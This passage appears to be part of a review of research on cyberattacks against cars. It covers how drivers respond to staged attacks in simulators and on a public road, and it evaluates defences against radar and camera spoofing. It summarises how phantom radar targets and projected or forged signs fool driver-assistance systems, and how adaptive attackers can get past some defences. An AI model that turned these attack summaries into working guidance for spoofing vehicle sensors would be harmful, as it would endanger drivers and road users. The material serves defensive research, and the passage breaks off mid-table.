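Eight people received training, eight received messages during the attacks, eight received both and eight received neither. The messages combined a spoken sentence with a symbol on the dashboard.

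The training consisted of 12 slides and took 10 to 15 minutes. It covered real incidents, why cars are vulnerable and how to respond. Participants then answered questions about five situations, such as what they would do if the car changed lanes by itself, and the experimenter corrected any wrong answers. The right answers included checking the surroundings, slowing down and pulling over.

#### When the messages arrived

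According to the 2024 paper, each attack lasted 2 to 4 seconds and the message came about 5 seconds after the attack began. If these figures are right, the message arrived about 1 to 3 seconds after the attack ended.

Other details suggest that the attacks lasted longer than 2 to 4 seconds. The dashboard lights came on repeatedly, and some drivers pulled over for the siren, drove on when it stopped and pulled over again when it restarted. The 2 to 4 seconds may be the length of a single burst, although the papers do not say so.

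In either case, drivers had no help for the first five seconds. At 39 mph, their average speed before the attacks, a car travels about 87 metres in that time. The messages therefore explained an event that was already under way or finished, and an earlier message might have worked better. A real car, unlike the simulator, would have to detect the attack before it could send one.

#### Pulling over

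Training clearly made drivers more likely to pull over. Parker and colleagues found that it multiplied the odds of pulling over by about 6.6 compared with the group that received nothing, while training and messages together multiplied them by about 52. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

These multipliers are very imprecise. The reported margins of error run from about 1.8 to 24 for the first and from about 6 to 480 for the second. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis appears to treat three drives by one person as if three different people had made them.

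Without training, the messages had no significant effect on whether drivers pulled over. Drivers looked at the messages when they appeared but did not reliably act on them. This is not surprising for the siren and the dashboard lights, because the message in those cases did not mention an attack or tell the driver to do anything.

#### Slowing down

The speed measurements partly support this explanation. The table shows the drop in average speed, in miles per hour, after each attack. The training comparison and the message comparison each include every driver.

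| Attack | Without training | With training | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False siren | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| False dashboard lights | 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Forced lane changes | 9.8 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 15.4 |

Messages significantly affected slowing only during the forced lane changes, when they told drivers to slow down and pull over. A direct instruction may work better than a vague one, but the lane changes were also the most alarming attack, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the danger. Judging by the statistics, the speed analysis for this attack included only 22 of the 32 drivers.

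The dashboard lights were the only case in which training significantly affected how much drivers slowed. Untrained drivers barely slowed for them, which is reasonable when a check engine light comes on but the car otherwise drives normally.

#### Reacting without looking

Zhang and colleagues estimate that trained drivers showed their first visible reaction 8.9 seconds sooner than untrained drivers, averaged over the three attacks. For the forced lane changes, they counted only pulling over as a reaction, so the figure combines quick glances with a slower manoeuvre.

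Trained drivers also looked around less. Wang and colleagues counted how often people checked their mirrors or changed the number of hands on the wheel. After the siren, trained drivers did so 4.6 times on average and untrained drivers 8.3 times. During the forced lane changes, the averages were 1.8 and 5.2. The 2024 paper concludes that training made people slow down immediately without gathering information about their surroundings, although the training had taught them to check. Part of the difference may simply be because parking usually ended the drive and left less time for looking.

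The evidence on hard braking is inconsistent. The simulator recorded more decelerations above 0.45 g (about 4.4 metres per second squared) among trained drivers, and Wang and colleagues treated these as a good response. But researchers watching the videos for the 2022 paper recorded nobody slamming on the brakes during the siren or dashboard attacks. Hard braking is also a questionable sign of safety when the siren is false and another car may be following.

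Drivers who admitted to more deliberate traffic violations slowed less after an attack. Those who scored high on disinhibition, a tendency to ignore social restraints, slowed more, which was unexpected because researchers usually associate this trait with risky driving. Zhang and colleagues tested many possible influences with only 32 participants, so these results need confirmation.

The strongest finding is that training helped, but the training group faced three staged attacks just after learning about cyberattacks and the recommended responses. People can therefore follow such advice minutes after learning it, but the experiment did not test whether they would remember it after a year of uneventful driving.

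### Attacks on a partly automated car

In Aliebrahimi's simulator experiment at Colorado State University, the car did most of the driving. The 20 participants, aged 21 to 48, set it to 55 mph with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, a Level 2 combination. They knew that they had to watch the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about cybersecurity. Each of them experienced four attacks in random order, one in the last minute of each drive:

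- **A blinding light** covered the windscreen for five seconds at a time, blocking the driver's view and the car's sensors. After about 30 seconds the car would hit a road worker unless the driver intervened.
- **An altered stop sign** had stickers on it, and the car did not respond to the sign.
- **A cycling traffic light** switched between green and red every two seconds in all directions, while other vehicles were crossing.
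- **A flickering dashboard** repeatedly went black and came back on.

After each drive, participants answered a question about what unusual thing they had noticed.

| Attack | Noticed it (of 20) | Stopped the car (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding light | 19 | 13 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 |
| Cycling traffic light | 19 | 14 |
| Flickering dashboard | 19 | 0 |

Across the 80 attacks, drivers stopped 37 times, braked without stopping 8 times and changed lanes once. In the other 34 cases they did nothing, which led to nine crashes.

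The most worrying result came from the blinding light, when seven people noticed that they could not see through the windscreen but let the car continue. Aliebrahimi attributes this to excessive trust in the automation. Participants may also have felt safe because they were in a simulator, so people are probably less likely to do the same on a real road.

The high rates of noticing are weaker evidence than they look, because the question was multiple choice. For the stop sign, the options were a traffic light that was off, an animal at the roadside, a physical change to the sign, and "not sure". Someone who had seen no animal could guess that the sign had changed, and could choose that answer without suspecting an attack.

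Stopping is an equally ambiguous measure. Drivers have to stop at a stop sign whether or not somebody has tampered with it, and three of the ten who stopped had not noticed the stickers. Those three evidently saw that the car was not slowing down and corrected it, as a Level 2 driver should, without knowing the cause.

Aliebrahimi also reports that people who were more familiar with cybersecurity had better situation awareness. Seven of 28 comparisons were statistically significant, but some of the groups compared were tiny. The situation awareness questions covered details such as the colour of the car behind, and the thesis does not report whether drivers who were more familiar with cybersecurity were more likely to stop.

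### A dashboard attack on a public road

In the most realistic experiment, reported in *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025), 50 people drove a medium-heavy truck in traffic on a 20-mile route around Fort Collins, Colorado. The truck weighed up to 26,000 pounds (about 12 tonnes) fully loaded, the limit for an ordinary licence there. Participants believed that the researchers wanted to identify drivers by their driving style.

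The researcher in the passenger seat started the attack about halfway along the route, on a quiet road with a 40 mph limit and a hard shoulder. It affected the instrument cluster, the panel of dials and warning lights behind the steering wheel. The speedometer and the engine-speed dial dropped to zero while the truck was still moving. All the warning lights came on, including a red stop-engine light, and a tone beeped twice a second.

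A hidden device replaced the messages sent to the instrument cluster, but the steering, brakes and engine worked normally. The attack ended after 60 seconds, or sooner if the driver pulled over and stopped.

Before setting off, the three groups of participants received different amounts of information. The uninformed group heard nothing about cyberattacks. The warned group heard that an attack was possible and that they should respond as they normally would. The protocol group heard the same warning, along with instructions to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over.

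Lanigan also compared 31 ordinary drivers with 19 professionals, who either held a commercial licence and drove heavy vehicles regularly or were trained firefighters.

| | Uninformed | Warned | Warned, with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers who stopped | 1 of 11 (9%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Professional drivers who stopped | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
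| Average distance during the attack, ordinary drivers | 828 m | 674 m | 224 m |
| Average distance during the attack, professionals | 520 m | 312 m | 254 m |
| Mean reaction time, all drivers | 30.29 s | 16.12 s | 7.53 s |

*Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, a journal article on the same experiment, gives the same main figures.

Lanigan had expected everyone to stop because the attack was so conspicuous, but ten of the 11 uninformed ordinary drivers kept going for the full minute with the speedometer at zero and a red stop light in front of them. They averaged a little over 30 mph, so some may have slowed without stopping. Others may have been looking for a better place to pull over, as even a driver who stopped after 70 seconds counted as not stopping.

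The thesis extrapolates that nine out of ten ordinary drivers would carry on during such an attack. Eleven participants are too few to support that conclusion, and the true share who would stop could be as high as about 41 percent. The participants were also in an unusual situation, driving an unfamiliar, university-owned truck with a researcher beside them who did not seem alarmed.

#### What the reaction times measure

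The reaction times look very long because Lanigan recorded when drivers took their foot completely off the accelerator, not when they noticed the attack. Drivers who only eased off did not yet count as having reacted, and those who never released the pedal were given a time of 60 seconds. A few 60-second times can raise a group's average considerably.

Average reaction times differed significantly between the uninformed and protocol groups, by about 23 seconds, but the 8.6-second difference between the warned and protocol groups was not statistically significant. The reaction times alone do not show that instructions help more than a warning. The stopping rates are much better evidence, because all ten ordinary drivers with the protocol stopped, compared with three of the ten who had only the warning.

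That comparison still favours the protocol. The warned drivers had been told to respond as usual, so those who kept driving were not disobeying anyone. Anyone in either informed group who asked about the attack was also told that it would not put them or others at risk, which gave drivers without instructions a good reason to keep going.

Lanigan also filled the uninformed group first, so that news of the attack would not reach its members. Only the assignment between the warned and protocol groups was random. Differences between early and late volunteers could therefore have affected the results for uninformed drivers, although recruitment alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 9 percent against 100 percent.

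Five of the six professionals who had received no advice about cyberattacks still stopped, presumably because they treated the event as a serious breakdown. This suggests that general training may be enough to handle an obvious failure.

### Further evidence on training

*Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026), which reports an experiment at Old Dominion University in Virginia, also found a benefit from training. Petkac randomly assigned people to a training or placebo programme, then exposed them to three types of attack during automated driving in a simulator. The training used 3M (mistake, mitigation, mastery), the method behind the Massachusetts slides.

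Trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than a placebo group. Using a placebo group improves on the Massachusetts design, in which the untrained drivers saw no presentation. The thesis's abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so it does not show how much the training helped.

The result also differs from the Massachusetts finding that trained drivers checked their mirrors less. Both could be true, because training may direct attention to the apparent source of the problem, such as the dashboard, and away from the surrounding traffic. Data on where drivers in the 2026 experiment stopped looking when they began to look at the attack would help test this explanation.

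Other researchers have studied opinions more than driving. Payre et al. (2022) questioned people after ransomware (software that demands payment to release a device) appeared in an automated-driving simulator. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, 50 people took simulated robo-taxi rides along a 5-mile route and rated each one. Their trust, perceived safety and willingness to use the service differed significantly between rides with no attack, a passive attack and an active attack. Passengers cannot brake or steer, so these ratings do not show what a driver would do.

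### Why these attacks differ from a false alert

The attacks in these experiments made the dashboard fail, took over the steering, or changed something the driver could see directly. None gave drivers a false blind-spot warning, forward collision warning or speed alert. A spoofed radar or camera, however, usually produces an ordinary alert on a dashboard that works normally.

The false siren in Massachusetts is the closest match to a false blind-spot warning, because it signalled a vehicle that was not there. Drivers looked for the vehicle, and their odds of checking the rear-view mirror were about 25 times as high as during the dashboard attack. This is encouraging for blind-spot warnings, which also indicate where to look. But a siren is loud and rare, while a regular driver sees the blind-spot light many times a day and may no longer check it.

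The stop sign and the blinding light in Colorado resemble attacks on a camera, but in both cases the simulator simply made the automation fail, and the driver had to notice that the car was not responding properly. Both cases show how people supervise a Level 2 car, but not how a Level 0 driver would judge a warning that seems wrong.

The time drivers have to respond also differs greatly. The truck's dashboard malfunctioned for up to a minute, whereas some of the phantoms in the camera experiments lasted a fraction of a second. A collision warning may leave only a few seconds to brake. The protocol group's average of 7.53 seconds, which would make most such warnings useless, almost certainly does not apply to them, because drivers have practised braking for the car ahead, but few have practised responding to a dashboard that fails all at once. For the same reason, the truck experiment cannot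 confirm or refute the 2.5-second reaction time that many attack simulations assume.

A project at Morgan State University in Maryland and Clemson University in South Carolina may help fill this gap. TraCR's *Investigating Driver Behavior Under Cyberattacks in Connected Vehicle Environments* (2026) describes the project's second phase, which runs from April 2026 to March 2027 with $168,244 in funding. TraCR is a transport cybersecurity research centre led by Clemson.

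The researchers plan to test three attacks on people in driving simulators, using an urban setting at Morgan State and a suburban one at Clemson:

- a false blind-spot warning
- false data about when a traffic light will change
- "phantom" information about a traffic signal ahead.

They also plan a demonstration with Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration and a library of standard attack scenarios for other researchers to reuse. Standard scenarios would be valuable because the existing experiments used different attacks, vehicles and definitions of a reaction. The project record lists the work as active and contains no results from either phase.

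The false blind-spot warning will be most informative if drivers have a reason to change lanes when it appears. On an empty road, a driver who ignores the light stays in the lane just like one who believes it. The test would also need true warnings, because otherwise a driver who learns to disregard every alert would appear to handle the attack perfectly.

### Whether drivers should stop

Aliebrahimi counted a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, because the car was compromised and steering around the problem would not have ended the attack. That makes sense for a car that changes lanes by itself or a truck whose dials have failed, because the driver knows the vehicle is malfunctioning and driving on could be dangerous.

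A driver who receives a subtle false alert does not know that it is false. Pulling over would not reveal whether a blind-spot warning is true, and it can require the lane change that the light is warning against.

Slowing down sharply has its own risks. In Massachusetts, trained drivers slowed from 39 to 26 mph on average after a meaningless siren. A following driver who stayed at 39 mph would then close a 30-metre gap in roughly five seconds.

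Drivers would also have to stop too often to keep following the advice to pull over. In the earlier example of a warning system where hazards were rare, the driver heard three or four false alarms an hour without any attack. A driver who pulled over for each one would stop every 15 to 20 minutes and would soon give up.

A reliable habit of stopping could even help an attacker. A thief might be able to stop a loaded truck on a quiet road with a convincing set of warning lights, without controlling its brakes. Every driver who had learned the protocol in Colorado stopped when such lights came on.

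For subtle alerts, the useful part of the protocol is its first step, checking the surroundings. What the driver should do next depends on the alert:

| Situation | What the driver can check | Cautious response while still unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot warning with an empty mirror | The area over the shoulder | Stay in the lane at a steady speed |
| Forward collision warning with no visible hazard | The road ahead, then the mirror | Ease off the accelerator and be ready to brake |
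| Speed alert that seems too low | Roadside signs | Slow down gradually until the next sign |
| Dashboard failure or unexpected steering | Traffic nearby and a safe place to stop | Slow down and pull over |

The experiments support only the response in the last row. The other responses follow from what each alert means, and none of the studies described here tested them. A driver who cannot tell whether the road ahead is clear should treat a collision warning as true and brake.

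The Massachusetts dashboard attack shows why future training should distinguish cyberattacks from ordinary faults. Check engine and airbag lights are familiar fault indicators that do not normally call for an immediate stop. Training made people slow down much more for these lights, and the researchers counted this as an improvement. None of the experiments included an ordinary fault for comparison, so they could not measure how often training leads people to stop unnecessarily.

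Training of this kind would not help with a suppressed alert, because the protocol begins only when the driver notices something strange. Drivers can protect themselves only by looking over their shoulder before every lane change, whether or not the blind-spot light is on.

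## Defences inside radar and camera systems

A driver often can't tell that a subtle alert is false, so it is better to stop a false signal inside the radar or camera system, before it produces a warning. Some defences make the sensor's signal harder to copy, while others check whether a reading is plausible. Many of these defences work against attackers who don't know about them but do much worse against attackers who adapt. There is little public evidence that manufacturers have built them into cars on sale.

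### Unpredictable radar timing

Most attacks that transmit a false radar signal depend on predicting when the radar will send its next frame of sweeps. Hunt and colleagues, whose MadRadar system estimates a radar's settings from six frames, therefore suggest that radars vary the slope of the sweeps, the interval between them and the length of the frame slightly and at random from one frame to the next. An attacker who gets the slope wrong misplaces the phantom object, and one who gets the interval wrong gives it the wrong velocity. If the frame length changes, the false signal starts at the wrong moment. The radar should lose little accuracy, because it can process each frame with the correct settings and keep them constant within the frame.

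The team tested part of this defence on their prototype radar by varying each frame's start time, almost always by less than 3 microseconds. This variation was enough to stop the attack from placing false vehicles accurately.

An adapted version of the attack detected the random timing and switched to hiding the real car. It spread its signal over about 1,000 metres of distance and 200 metres per second of velocity, so it no longer needed precise timing. The radar again failed to detect the car.

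Random timing therefore stopped the precise attack but not the crude one. The crude attack may be easier to notice because it covered about two-thirds of the prototype radar's distance range and all of its velocity range. A check on the overall noise level might detect it, although Hunt and colleagues did not test one.

Slow randomisation would offer little protection. If a radar sends a frame every 80 milliseconds, MadRadar needs about half a second to observe six frames. If the radar changed its settings once a second, the attacker could use them for the other half-second. If it changed them once a minute, it would be exposed more than 99 percent of the time. Randomising only the start time, as in this test, has a similar weakness because the attacker can still learn the slope and the interval.

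### Frequency hopping

*BlueFMCW* (2020) describes a radar that divides each frequency sweep into equal pieces and transmits them in random order. A real echo returns in the same order, so the difference between the sent and returned frequencies stays constant and every piece gives the same distance. If an attacker transmits an ordinary sweep or guesses the wrong order, that difference changes from piece to piece, and the false signal spreads over many distances instead of forming one phantom object.

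Each piece covers only a small part of the radar's frequency span, which would normally make nearby objects harder to tell apart. With a span of 1 GHz, for example, the full sweep can separate objects 15 centimetres apart, but a piece covering 1/32 of the sweep can only separate objects at least 4.8 metres apart. The radar avoids this loss by putting the received pieces back in their original order and combining them into one continuous signal.

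The researchers simulated a radar that used 32 pieces against one to ten attacking or interfering radars, up to 200 metres away. They measured how clearly the real echo stood out instead of a detection or false-alarm rate, because the method suppresses phantoms and does not flag them. In the ideal case, each piece puts its share of the false signal at a different distance, which reduces the strongest false peak to about a thousandth (1/32²) of its original power.

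The scattered signal still raises the background noise, which can hide weak echoes from distant or small objects. Hopping has no effect with some combinations of the radar's piece width and sampling rate, because they put the false signal at the same distance every time.

The simulated attackers were fairly weak, as the real echo was about 1.8 to 4 times as strong as the false signal. A real attacker can easily overpower the echo from a distant car. A later version of *BlueFMCW* adds a hardware test, but the test shows only that the radar can recombine the pieces of its signal, not that it can resist an attack.

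Vennam and colleagues argue that hopping would not stop mmSpoof, because their device reflects the radar's own signal with the hopping order intact, but they did not test this. As they say, the device's frequency shift would give the same false distance in every piece, but the phases might no longer match once the radar put the pieces back in order. This could blur the phantom, though it probably would not remove it.

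*Frequency-shifted FMCW method against DRFM spoofing attacks* describes a related defence against attackers who record a radar's signal and repeat it. The radar divides each sweep into parts and shifts their frequencies before transmitting them. In *Frequency shifted ECCM method for FMCW radars against DRFM spoofing attacks*, Suna Yazar (2024) evaluated the method in three simulated scenarios and described it as simple and cheap because it uses analogue circuits.

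Fast hopping is harder to build than to simulate. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026) write in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* that changing the frequency arbitrarily from one sweep to the next is still challenging in practice. Their study deals with accidental interference, but a defence against spoofing would need the same hardware.

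### Mixed sweep shapes

Vennam and colleagues accept that a radar could defeat their device by using a different slope for every sweep. This works because the effect of the device's frequency shift depends on the slope. In the earlier example, with a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a shift of 3 MHz moved a phantom by 15 metres. With a slope of 20, the same shift moves it by

c × 3 MHz ÷ (2 × 20 MHz per microsecond) = 22.5 m

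If the radar switches between these slopes, a real car still appears at the same distance while the phantom jumps by 7.5 metres, so the radar can reject the phantom.

The order of the slopes must be random, because an attacker could learn a fixed pattern. An attacker with faster electronics might also measure each sweep as it arrives and correct the shift in time. The defence requires much more complex processing, since the radar can no longer treat all the sweeps in a frame as identical.

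### Listening while the radar is silent

A radar can also stop transmitting at random moments and listen. Real echoes end almost at once, so a signal that continues must come from another source. Sun and colleagues cite PyCRA, an earlier scheme that uses a similar random challenge to protect magnetic and RFID sensors.

One research group proposes that car radar send sweeps with random settings and check whether the returned signal matches. The group also proposes radio fingerprinting, which looks for characteristics that distinguish an attacker's signal from a genuine echo. It implemented both defences and reports that they reliably detected its own roadside attacks.

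An attacker who reacts quickly may escape a silence check by stopping the false signal before the sensor detects it. *Sampling Race* explains that the secret in PyCRA is the timing of the changes in the sensor's signal, and that the sensor needs time to detect a false signal.

An attacker's transmitter that needs a microsecond or more to recognise a change in the radar's signal would probably react too slowly to avoid detection. But mmSpoof reflects the radar's own signal, so it stops when the radar stops. Listening while the radar is silent therefore protects better against attackers who transmit their own signal than against devices that return the radar's.

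Radars on other cars can also cause false alarms. Miccoli and colleagues simulated a congested motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre and five radars on each, or 750 radars per kilometre. In such traffic, a signal that arrives while a radar has paused its own transmission may come from another car, so it doesn't prove that somebody is attacking the radar.

In one method, each radar listens between frames and switches to a random new frequency if the interference is too strong. Listening takes little time away from measuring, because the front radars were already idle half the time and the corner radars, the type used for blind-spot warning, three-quarters of the time. In the other method, the radar counts damaged sweeps while transmitting and changes frequency if there are too many. Listening first worked better than counting when the radars had a wide range of frequencies to choose from,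 but worse when the range was narrow.

Changing frequency makes sense when the interference is accidental, because the other radar is not tracking the change. An attacker who keeps listening could find the new frequency and resume the attack.

### Checking whether a radar target behaves like a vehicle

The cheapest radar defences need only software. One compares a target's measured velocity with its change in distance. This exposes simple phantoms, but not those created by Komissarov and Wool or by Vennam and colleagues, because their velocity matched their change in distance.

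Radar can also check signal strength, because a car at 5 metres should return an echo about 2,400 times as strong as the same car at 35 metres. Vennam and colleagues' device could imitate this difference too. Each of its two antenna arrays could vary the power by a factor of 1,000, and together they more than covered the range needed.

The radar can't check echo strength very strictly. A lorry returns a much stronger echo than a motorcycle, and a car's echo changes with its angle to the radar, so a narrow range of accepted strengths would also reject real vehicles.

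High-resolution imaging radar is harder to fool because it can show a vehicle's shape. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that such a radar, combined with advanced software, could detect that their phantom is false, but they expect the attack would still reduce the system's overall performance.

Attacks that hide a car require a different defence. Ordean and Garcia's test suggests that a radar may be harder to fool if it sets its detection threshold by ranking the neighbouring cells instead of averaging them. Hunt and colleagues expect that they could extend their attack to this method, but have not demonstrated it.

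Software can also learn from examples to recognise false signals. *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) describes a detector for spoofing with an electronically adjustable reflective panel. It detected 99.09 percent of 10,000 spoofed samples and raised false alarms on 0.42 percent of 10,000 genuine ones. These figures apply to a system that combines sensing with communication, not to an ordinary car radar. They also provide little evidence of how the detector would handle kinds of spoofing missing from its training data.

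### Telling a phantom sign from a real one

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues proposed a phantom detector called GhostBusters alongside their 2020 experiments with projected signs and pedestrians. It uses only the car's existing camera. After the ordinary software has found a sign, four small neural networks examine it:

- **Context:** whether the surroundings are a likely place for a sign
- **Surface:** whether the sign has the texture of a real one or shows leaves or bricks underneath
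- **Light:** whether its brightness is normal for the scene
- **Depth:** whether the movement between two frames fits a solid object at the roadside.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four, which helps because a phantom may pass one check and fail another. For example, a sign projected onto a smooth white wall might have a convincing surface but an unusual brightness and an unlikely position.

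The team reports that GhostBusters detected 99.4 percent of phantoms with no false positives. This is an excellent result, but the true false positive rate may not be zero. If a detector accepted all 1,000 real signs in a test, it could still reject up to about 0.3 percent of real signs in general.

Some real signs also resemble phantoms. Electronic speed limit signs emit light, temporary signs at roadworks stand in unusual places, and dirt or snow can change a sign's surface. The detector would need many examples of such signs to avoid rejecting them.

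An attacker who knew about the four checks could choose a false sign that passes more of them. A printed sign has a normal surface and reflects light normally, so an altered advertisement would mainly have to pass the context and depth checks. A well-made forged sign on a roadside pole could pass all four, because it is a solid object in a plausible place and the image alone can't show whether the authorities put it there.

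### Training a camera system for flashing lights

Feldman and colleagues developed a defence called Caracetamol against the emergency lights in their PaniCar study. They first tried four existing methods for removing glare from images, but the average confidence score stayed below 0.6 with both detectors they tested. For one of them, Faster R-CNN, all four methods gave a lower average than the 0.63 it achieved on unaltered images. Three of the methods also took at least 40 milliseconds per image, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

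Caracetamol runs two detectors on each image. The car's original detector analyses the unaltered image, and a retrained copy analyses a version from which a neural network has removed the glare. The system combines both sets of detections, so it keeps every vehicle that the original detector found.

The researchers had few pictures of emergency lights at night, so they added artificial red or blue lights to about 27,500 night-time road images for the retraining. They tested the system on real videos from YouTube. The table compares the original detectors with the path that removes glare and uses the retrained copy:

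| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Detections above 0.5 | Detections above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.59 | 51% to 100% | 24% to 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 71% to 95% | 28% to 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.23 | 47% to 56% | 23% to 21% |

*Each cell gives the original figure followed by the figure with the defence.*

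The benefit depends on the score a car requires before it accepts a detection. With the defence, every YOLOv3 detection scored above 0.5 but far fewer scored above 0.8, so a car with a strict threshold might gain little. The improvement for SSD was small at either threshold.

The most useful part of the defence also differed between detectors. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone raised the average confidence to 0.80, and removing the glare added only 0.01. For YOLOv3, retraining alone raised it to 0.54 and removing the glare alone lowered it to 0.48, but doing both raised it to 0.71.

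On one graphics processor, removing the glare increased processing time from 21 to 26 milliseconds per image for YOLOv3 and from 32 to 37 for Faster R-CNN. These times appear to leave out the original detector, which also has to run. A car would therefore need more computing power than these figures suggest, or it would take longer to process each image.

The study did not measure false alarms. This is a significant omission, because a system that keeps all the original detections and adds new ones can't remove false vehicles and may create more. The study also did not test an attacker who adapts. Feldman and colleagues argue that an attacker could not apply the usual calculated image changes to emergency lights, but lights with unfamiliar colours or patterns might still cause trouble.

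### Checking distances from stereo cameras

Training against known attacks has been less successful for stereo cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* describes an unusually demanding test in which researchers retrained three stereo programs on images containing patterns that had fooled them, then searched for new patterns that would fool the retrained versions.

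The programs became highly resistant to the old patterns, but the new ones still caused substantial errors. Testing only the old patterns would have made the defence look much better than it was, and would have been unrealistic because an attacker who can obtain the updated software can search for new patterns.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues likewise found that existing defences did not stop their 2026 attack, which uses simple repeating patterns. They propose using the similarity scores from stereo matching to detect and suppress wrong distance estimates. These scores measure how closely a point in one image resembles each possible match in the other.

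Most objects have one match that scores clearly best, while a repeating pattern has several with similar scores. Software could use this difference to identify repeating patterns and treat distances based on them as unreliable.

Fences, railings and radiator grilles also repeat, so a strict check could discard correct distances for real obstacles. An attacker who knew about the check might use a less regular pattern that makes one wrong match look best. That should be harder than printing simple stripes, but the carefully designed patterns in *DepthVanish* suggest it may be possible.

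### The price of a false rejection

A filter that discards phantoms will sometimes discard a real car or sign. The system then gives no warning, or keeps displaying an old speed limit. Because real objects are far more common than phantoms, even a low rate of these errors can do more harm than the attacks.

Suppose a large group of cars encounters 100,000 real hazards that call for a warning and 10 phantoms. The first filter in the table has the error rates of the 2026 radar detector, used only as an illustration. The second, a hypothetical filter, catches fewer phantoms but rarely rejects a real object.

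| | No filter | Strict filter | Cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of phantoms rejected | 0% | 99.09% | 90% |
| Share of real hazards rejected | 0% | 0.42% | 0.01% |
| False alarms from phantoms | 10 | About 0.1 | 1 |
| Real hazards missed because of the filter | 0 | 420 | 10 |

The strict filter prevents about 10 false alarms but causes 420 missed alerts. The cautious one prevents 9 and causes 10. In general, a filter prevents more false alarms than it causes missed alerts only if

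phantoms ÷ real hazards > f ÷ d

where f is the share of real hazards that it rejects and d the share of phantoms. For the strict filter, there would have to be more than one phantom for every 236 real hazards. If a missed alert is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the filter is worthwhile only with more than one phantom for every 24.

The paper on the radar detector argues that it is particularly important not to miss attacks, because a false alarm may only trigger an unnecessary defensive action. But the harm from a false alarm depends on the action. Recording a suspicious signal for later analysis does little harm if the signal was genuine, but deleting a real vehicle from the car's picture of the road could cause a crash.

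A filter could reject fewer real hazards by waiting for several suspicious frames before it rejects an object. Successive frames are usually similar, so the filter's errors are not independent. If they were, the strict filter would reject a real hazard three times in a row less than once in 10 million cases. Waiting also means that a brief phantom can trigger a warning before the filter removes it.

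### Defences in cars on sale

Hunt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no commercially available millimetre-wave radar supported the random changes they suggested. In 2026, Miccoli and colleagues described a radar that chooses one frequency and never changes it as "likely representative" of those on the market. Miccoli's team includes an employee of the chip maker NXP Semiconductors, which gives the judgement some weight, but they did not survey actual products.

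Another chip maker, Analog Devices, expects this to change. Its *Automotive Radar Sensors and Congested Radio Spectrum* says current ways of avoiding jamming might be adequate for now, but the growing number of radars will require more resilient methods, such as complex sweep patterns. Congestion may therefore give manufacturers a stronger reason than security to introduce unpredictable sweeps. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* calls for security standards specific to radio sensing, which would give manufacturers another reason.

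Manufacturers may also have defences that they don't disclose. Mobileye is the only manufacturer here that describes a defence in its own products. It says it gives less weight to new signs that other cars have not followed.

Tesla's response to the PaniCar study was less specific. Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to the makers of all seven driver assistance systems in the study, but Tesla's is the only manufacturer's reply in their paper. Tesla thanked them and pointed out the limits of its bug bounty programme, but did not say whether its cars had the problem or whether it planned a fix.

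## Cross-checks, backup systems and rules for the whole vehicle

If a false signal gets past the defences inside a radar or camera, the car can still check it against other information. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not always which source is wrong or whether the driver needs a warning. Emergency braking can act as a backup if it has its own reliable data. The rules for new cars require manufacturers to manage cyber risks but include no fixed test with a false radar echo or a forged sign.

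### What the sources should agree on

| Comparison | What should match | Harmless reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | An object's direction, distance and speed | Glare, darkness or an object that reflects radar poorly |
| New reading and past motion | The object's position and the position its earlier speed predicts | Hard braking, or a vehicle emerging from behind a lorry |
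| Camera and map | The speed limit | Roadworks or an outdated map |
| Radar and another car's radio message | The distance between the two cars | Errors in satellite positioning |

The car has to tolerate small mismatches because no sensor is perfect. Suppose that the radar's distance readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the camera's have one of 3 metres. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

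√(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04 m

A check with a threshold of three standard deviations accepts a difference of up to about 9 metres. It would usually expose the 15-metre shift in the earlier radar example, but not a shift of 8 metres. At a closing speed of 8.9 metres per second, the 8-metre shift would still delay a collision warning by 0.9 seconds. The check therefore limits the error an attacker can introduce, unless the attacker deceives both sensors in the same way.

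A map is a weaker check on a speed limit sign, because the European Commission's rules give real signs precedence over it. Maps also become less reliable as a car ages, because manufacturers must provide free updates for only seven years after building the car.

The rules leave more room for a check on how long a sign is visible. Speed assistance only has to recognise signs in clear view for at least one second, and at normal speeds it has until two seconds after the car passes the sign to do so. A manufacturer could therefore design the system to ignore a sign that appears for 125 or 500 milliseconds and still comply.

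### What to do when sensors disagree

When only one sensor reports a hazard, the system can drop the alert, show it as uncertain, warn anyway or hand over to the driver. A Level 2 system hands over by asking the driver to take control. A system that only warns can tell the driver that it is temporarily unavailable.

The table shows the effect of each choice, assuming that the radar and the camera each have the accuracy used in the earlier base-rate example, that their errors are independent and that 100 of 100,000 intervals contain a hazard. The last column also assumes that an attacker blinds the camera the whole time.

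| Response when only one sensor reports a hazard | False alarms | Missed hazards | Missed hazards with the camera blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the alert | 10 | 10 | 100 |
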